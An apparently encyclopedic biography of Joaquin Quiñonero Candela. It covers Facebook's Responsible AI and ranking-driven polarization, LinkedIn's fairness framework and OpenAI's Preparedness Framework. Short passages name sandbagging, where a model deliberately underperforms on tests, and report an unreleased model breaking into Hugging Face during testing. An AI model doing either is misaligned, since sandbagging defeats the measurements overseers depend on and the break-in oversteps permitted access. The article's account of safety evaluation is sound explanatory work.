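| Maximizing engagement was linked to polarization | Facebook task force formed in 2017, also reported by the *Journal* | A correlation |
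| Models showed users increasingly extreme views, and users became more polarized | Unnamed former Facebook researcher | Hao gives no figures or study designs |
| Posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules | Zuckerberg's public note, 2018 | A simplified chart |
| Partisan pages that regularly posted misinformation got the most engagement | New York University study | Does not isolate the effect of ranking |

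Facebook disputed the *Journal*'s reporting. Quiñonero Candela told Hao that people often unfairly cast AI as "the culprit" and that lies would spread with or without it. When she asked whether algorithms had really done nothing to change the problem, he said he did not know. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that Hao's article was full of factual errors. *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (The Next Web, 2021) quotes tweets in which he argued that polarization in the United States began rising before Facebook existed and had fallen in many other countries where people use it just as much. He blamed cable news and talk radio. His argument is a fair objection to blaming Facebook alone for polarization, but it does not address whether ranking helps falsehoods spread.

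Hao also argued that nobody at Facebook had the job of fixing the ranking. Responsible AI had no mandate to do so, and after the company gave her a list of its other projects on harmful content, she concluded that no other team had one either. Quiñonero Candela said the job belonged to other teams and that his own could not study everything. A spokesperson said the work was spread among the teams that knew each part of the platform.

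LeCun pointed to Facebook's response in Myanmar, where the company removed fake government accounts, hired Burmese-speaking moderators and built hate-speech detectors. These measures catch harmful posts but don't change the ranking's goal. Zuckerberg's 2018 note proposed showing posts lower in the feed if they came close to breaking the rules. That changes the ranking only for posts that a detector recognizes, and Hao notes that detectors need thousands of examples of each new kind of falsehood.

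Finally, Hao argued that Facebook chose to work on bias because it suited growth. In her account, this work answered Republican complaints and prepared the company for regulation without requiring any change to how it ranked posts. Her evidence for this motive is mostly the timing of the September meeting. In a later interview, Hickey's *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis*, she said she was not sure whether anyone at the meeting had explicitly discussed Trump's campaign. Facebook denied the motive and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". It had announced Fairness Flow in May 2018, before Trump's tweet, which supports its denial to some extent but does not explain why the lab's ideas about polarization got so much less support.

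### Experiments on social media feeds

In 2023, researchers published experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election. One showed users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and another fewer reshared posts. Neither reduced polarization, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). But ranking and resharing strongly shaped users' exposure to political content, according to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). Engagement remained the goal of the ranking in both experiments, so they test Hao's claim only indirectly.

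Experiments on other rankings have found effects on attitudes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* reports a controlled experiment outside Facebook in which personalized rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarization. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, which changed how those users felt about the other party.

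The closest test on Facebook is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), in which 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit saw either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives. The alternatives reduced polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The researchers call this a small change in their summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. As the title indicates, engagement did not fall, although Facebook's task force had expected that reducing polarization would lower it.

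On this evidence, "I don't know" was a defensible answer about polarization but a weaker one about which posts people see, because Zuckerberg himself had written in 2018 that posts close to breaking the rules get more engagement.

### Departure and outside posts

Quiñonero Candela resigned in September 2021 after nine and a half years at Facebook and took a break, according to MIT Media Lab's *Responsible AI with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela* (2021). In November 2023, *The Information* reported that the company, by then called Meta, had broken up the Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

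He also held three posts outside these companies. MIT Media Lab confirms that he sat on the board of the Partnership on AI, an organization concerned with AI's effects on society, and on the Spanish government's AI advisory board. The third was a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, for which the only source is his LinkedIn profile.

### Separating the model from the product at LinkedIn

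Teams at Facebook had applied different definitions of fairness to the same models. Quiñonero Candela joined LinkedIn in 2022 and helped write a framework there that assigns decisions about fairness in advance. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides fairness into equal treatment by the model and equity in the product.

Their example is a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the qualified people, an accurate model will give this result. Engineers are responsible for making the model as accurate for women as for men. Whether the recruiter should see more women is a question of product strategy. LinkedIn can, for example, point out that women are underrepresented in the results and suggest broader search criteria.

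LinkedIn's engineers measure equal treatment in two ways. When a model distributes something scarce, such as places in a list of recommended people, they test for predictive parity: among people with the same score, the outcome should not depend on the group. Facebook's test covered only scores near the decision threshold, but LinkedIn's covers the whole range because every score affects a ranking. When nothing is scarce, as when members search for jobs, the model must meet a minimum standard for every group.

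Product equity has no single measure. It requires research into the barriers people face, and LinkedIn can also track each group's share and number of opportunities over time. If a list grows from 75 men and 25 women to 75 men and 40 women, women's share rises without any man losing a place.

The team tested the framework on "People Also Viewed", a list of suggested profiles. Women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating them. LinkedIn's rules required engineers to look for the cause and try remedies that did not use gender first. These barely helped:

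| Method | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Original model | 13.3% |
| More information about members, without gender | 13.1% |
| Best gender-blind choice of information | 10.7% |
| Gender added to the model | 2.8% |
| Scores adjusted separately for men and women | 0% |

The team chose to adjust scores separately by gender. For example, if women with a score of 0.20 connect 23% of the time, their score becomes 0.23. This makes a given score mean the same for everyone, though using gender may look like unequal treatment.

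Higher scores would also make women more visible, which could expose them to harassment, so the team ran a live test. Clicks and other actions on profiles rose by 2%. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported slightly fewer as unwanted, though they also replied to slightly fewer messages. The comparison is approximate because the same woman could appear in both versions of the list.

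Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that predictive parity can preserve existing inequality. If members of a group have rarely used the site, the model has little evidence about them and may rank even a well-qualified member too low to be seen, a problem Bing also had with new ads. The researchers propose setting aside perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified, and learning from the results.

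All of these tests require knowing who belongs to which group. LinkedIn lets engineers test their models without seeing members' demographic data, but it often does not have those data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members. These members volunteered the information, so they may not be typical. When LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for this, they could tell which way a model was biased but could not reliably estimate by how much.

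## Preparedness, recruiting and a return to technical work at OpenAI, 2024–2026

Quiñonero Candela moved from LinkedIn to OpenAI in March 2024. He said in the July 2025 OpenAI conversation that he first joined a tiny safety team working on human-AI interaction. OpenAI then asked him to help with Preparedness, its work on catastrophic risks.

It is unclear when he took charge. His profile gives March 2024, but *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 article in Obsolete, dates his appointment to July 2024, after OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, from the post to research on AI reasoning. July fits better with his own account, in which he had another job at the company first. His profile probably counts the whole period as one post.

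He also oversaw Preparedness with Lilian Weng, another senior executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Obsolete, citing *The Information*, reports that Tejal Patwardhan managed daily operations. His profile lists him as head of Preparedness until April 2025, but on 14 April he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern three weeks earlier. If he started in July 2024, he led Preparedness for eight or nine months.

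### How Preparedness tested a model

In the July 2025 conversation, he listed the dangers the team studied: a person using AI to create a new biological weapon, a sophisticated AI-powered cyberattack, and models that develop objectives people cannot control. He loved the team's scientific approach, which was to design tests that could give a "quantitative assessment" of these dangers, while other people had "vibe-based discussions".

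OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which model abilities the company tests for and what it must do in response to each result. The first version, from December 2023, was in force while Quiñonero Candela led the preparedness work. It made the Preparedness team responsible for research, testing and forecasting, and required the team to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company. According to his Stackforce profile, he chaired that committee, and his team produced or oversaw every system card, the public report on a model's safety tests. If so, he led both the team that gathered the evidence and the committee that reviewed it.

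OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, describes the process in more detail. Its example is biological weapons:

1. **Choose an ability.** Staff look for a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Here, somebody with basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological weapon.
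2. **Set thresholds.** A model reaches "High" if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.
3. **Test the model.** Automated tests cover five stages, from the first idea to release of the weapon. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its strongest settings and the best supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
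4. **Compare the results with the threshold.** OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can accept the result or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
5. **Judge the safeguards.** A model at the High level may still be safe to release if it reliably refuses dangerous requests, if monitoring catches misuse in time, or if only trusted people have access.
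6. **Decide.** The Safety Advisory Group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the decision.
7. **Publish.** OpenAI releases the results and its reasons, with some details removed.

Quantitative tests narrow the argument about whether a model is dangerous, but people still have to interpret them. The framework gives no figure for "meaningful" help, and the committee is supposed to use "holistic judgment" as well as scores. The framework also treats each round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

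The Safety Advisory Group has a fixed place in release decisions but, like Responsible AI at Facebook, it can only advise. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and chair, and they can reject its recommendations or decide without it. A committee of the company's board may review the leaders' decisions, and the board may reverse them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases for which the company had published Preparedness findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Obsolete points out that people could use deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, for weeks before OpenAI published the tool's safety report.

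### What version 2 changed

OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025, the day after Quiñonero Candela's LinkedIn post.

| | First version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities tracked | Cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
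| Main reports | Preparedness Scorecard | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
| Checking safeguards | Repeat the ability tests with the safeguards on | Test how well each safeguard works |

OpenAI called the old way of checking safeguards "flawed", probably because a low score with safeguards on doesn't show how easily people can get around them. For example, a hypothetical model might be able to answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions but refuse all except 2 with its safeguards on. Anybody who found a wording that got around the refusals could still get it to answer 80. Version 2 therefore proposes measuring how much effort skilled testers need to find such a wording.

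The new category, AI self-improvement, covers models that speed up AI research. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One sign of Critical is that, for several months in a row, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, in the framework's example). If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

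Version 2 tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify. It kept its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of influence campaigns, but it no longer uses persuasion tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards under the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) treated this change as the main news in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. A slow shift in public opinion, however large, would be hard to fit under the criteria, which favour sudden disasters.

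OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of research categories, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. The list also includes "sandbagging", where a model does worse on a test than it could, which would undermine the measurements that everything else depends on.

Another provision lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

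Quiñonero Candela's profile credits him with driving the creation of version 2. An OpenAI spokesperson was more reserved, telling Obsolete that he "was really closely involved in preparing the successor". Neither account specifies which provisions were his.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had earlier promised to test versions of its models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests show what an attacker might achieve with extra training and give some warning of what the next model may do.

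Version 2 largely supports Adler. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI is going to release a model's weights, the numbers needed to run and retrain it. It also requires OpenAI to reassess a model when it lets customers fine-tune it, if doing so could plausibly take the model past a threshold. These rules cover the most obvious routes for an outside attacker, but they are narrower than the promise Adler described.

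OpenAI does not appear to have answered him directly. A spokesperson responded to a related *Financial Times* report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, and told Obsolete that its practices "continue to be really rigorous".

In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document for Californian and European law that kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026). In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra was the first to reach the Critical level, which it did for cybersecurity. OpenAI then called for written safety arguments before certain training runs continue, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

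### Leaving Preparedness

OpenAI had not announced that Quiñonero Candela was leaving the role. His LinkedIn post did, three weeks late, under the opening "I'm an intern!"

Obsolete saw the change as part of a pattern. OpenAI had also moved Mądry without an announcement. In May 2024 it had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of AI smarter than humans, and it later lost Weng and John Schulman, a co-founder who led work on alignment. Obsolete worried that outsiders could no longer tell who was responsible for safety, since version 2 gives the Safety Advisory Group large duties without naming its members. An unnamed former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to find out what OpenAI had promised and who was working on it. The unannounced leadership changes are consistent with this account, though it comes from only one person.

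The spokesperson explained that OpenAI had reorganized, putting all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spreading the Preparedness work across teams for abilities, tests and safeguards. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had chaired the group for two months, so Quiñonero Candela must have given up the chair by about mid-February. The spokesperson said the group's leadership rotates, with one-year terms, and that Quiñonero Candela would probably stay involved in Preparedness in some way.

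Quiñonero Candela said in July 2025 that the idea of returning to technical work had been growing since he became a manager in 2009. He said he went to meetings and used jargon about systems he had not built, and felt more and more like an impostor. Near the end of 2024, as he was finishing at Preparedness, the chief executive, Sam Altman, offered him a bigger leadership role, but he asked to be an intern instead.

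Quiñonero Candela may have left Preparedness both because he wanted to write code and because OpenAI was reorganizing, and nothing in Obsolete's account shows that the company pushed him out. But his reasons for leaving do not resolve the concern about who took over. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that Preparedness still had no dedicated permanent head and that OpenAI was advertising the job at $550,000 a year plus equity.

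In February 2026 OpenAI gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at its rival Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. That August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. But OpenAI told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed and that the leaders for each subject reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that separate people are responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity, which resembles the arrangement OpenAI described when Quiñonero Candela left.

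### Three months on the health team

The internship lasted about three months, until June 2025. Quiñonero Candela said he had not touched code for 15 years (11 in his LinkedIn post) and had never been a good programmer, having learned on the research software MATLAB. He first contributed documentation and later reorganized many thousands of lines of the team's code.

His profile also lists him as a co-author of HealthBench, an open benchmark that measures how well and how safely language models perform in realistic healthcare conversations. Models are meant to score high on HealthBench, unlike on the Preparedness tests, where a high score was a warning of dangerous abilities.

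In July 2025 he cited HealthBench as a reason to expect OpenAI to invest more in healthcare. He also mentioned a study with Penda, a healthcare provider in Nairobi, in which AI assisted doctors during about 40,000 patient visits. He said all of the visits had benefited but did not say how the researchers had measured this, so his remark is weak evidence of how much patients gained.

### Recruiting

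Quiñonero Candela became OpenAI's head of recruiting in June 2025. He had told the company's chief people officer over dinner about the code he was writing, and she replied that the company needed someone to lead recruiting. He offered to recommend people before he realized she meant him. He thought it over for about a week and accepted because he wanted to help build the company over several years. He said the move would have made little sense as a step towards another technical leadership post.

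Five weeks into the job, he said OpenAI wanted people who take responsibility for a problem from start to finish, build things without waiting for permission, stay curious and have a record of solving hard problems. He especially valued people who help colleagues and have small egos. Expertise in AI mattered less. The company's residency programme had taken people from physics and biochemistry, and one professional poker player. When he himself applied to OpenAI, his recruiter told him that interviewers had liked his willingness to take a role several levels below others he could have had.

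He therefore advised candidates to explain how they reason, because interviewers care more about that than about the right answer, and to describe what they built instead of their titles or the size of their teams. OpenAI turned the advice into a guide for applicants, which also suggests practising with ChatGPT's voice mode.

He thought AI could help recruiters find people without a polished LinkedIn profile by searching papers, code and online forums. It could also transcribe interviews and help interviewers write up their notes, which he wanted within a couple of hours. He hoped this would make comparisons between candidates fairer. He admitted that OpenAI was struggling to reply to all its applicants and wanted AI to help. But he insisted that humans would make the hiring decisions and that AI would not replace recruiters.

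Quiñonero Candela wanted to hear from everyone on his recruiting staff, so a manager suggested having ChatGPT interview them by voice. The answers came to almost 75,000 words. ChatGPT's summary missed important details, often ones conveyed by a person's tone, so he spent 10 to 12 hours reading everything and wrote his own. Automatic interview notes could lose the same kind of detail about a candidate, which is why a human might need to read more than the summary.

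People whose best work belongs to an employer, or who have no time to publish, are hard to find by searching online. Asked how OpenAI could find brilliant people who are quiet and do not apply, Quiñonero Candela mentioned referrals but said there had to be "some output somewhere", such as writing or code. LinkedIn's models had a similar problem with members who had rarely used the site.

According to his profile, he doubled hiring throughput in roughly six months while keeping standards high. The profile does not define throughput or give a starting figure, and no other source confirms the claim. OpenAI was growing quickly at the time, so a larger recruiting team and more open jobs could account for much of the increase.

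### Which skills last, and whom to trust

An audience member in July 2025 asked what talent would mean once AI could do most work. Quiñonero Candela said he did not know, but he expected AI to take over tasks that need deep knowledge as well as repetitive ones, and pointed out that it was already becoming good at science.

He thought communication, leadership and resolving conflicts would keep their value because people would still have to work together. He thought the same of managing AI agents. He had watched programmers run many coding agents at once. They divided a project into stages, had the agents explain their choices, and saved each stage so they could go back if something failed. Somebody would also have to judge whether a piece of work was worth doing and whether the AI had done it well. Judging the AI's work requires knowing a subject well enough to spot mistakes, and that knowledge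 may be harder to keep if people no longer do the work themselves.

He also told a story from a responsible-AI workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2018 or 2019. Somebody asked the cellist Yo-Yo Ma what it would take for him to trust an AI as it became more powerful. Ma answered that he would need to know who had built it and what their intentions and values were. Quiñonero Candela agreed. He said the focus should be on the humans in order to build beneficial AI, and gave this as a reason to care about a company's culture when hiring.

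This standard differs from the one he had praised at Preparedness, where tests measured the model regardless of what its makers intended. The two can be used together, since people choose the tests and decide what to do about the results. But the public can apply Ma's standard only if it knows who those people are, and version 2 of the framework does not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

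At the time of the talk he also sat on the technical advisory board of Inditex, the Spanish clothing company that owns Zara, according to OpenAI's biography of him.

In February 2026 he left recruiting and became a member of technical staff at OpenAI. His profile, which still listed him there in May 2026, describes the job as a hands-on return to "frontier AI systems" but doesn't mention a specific project.
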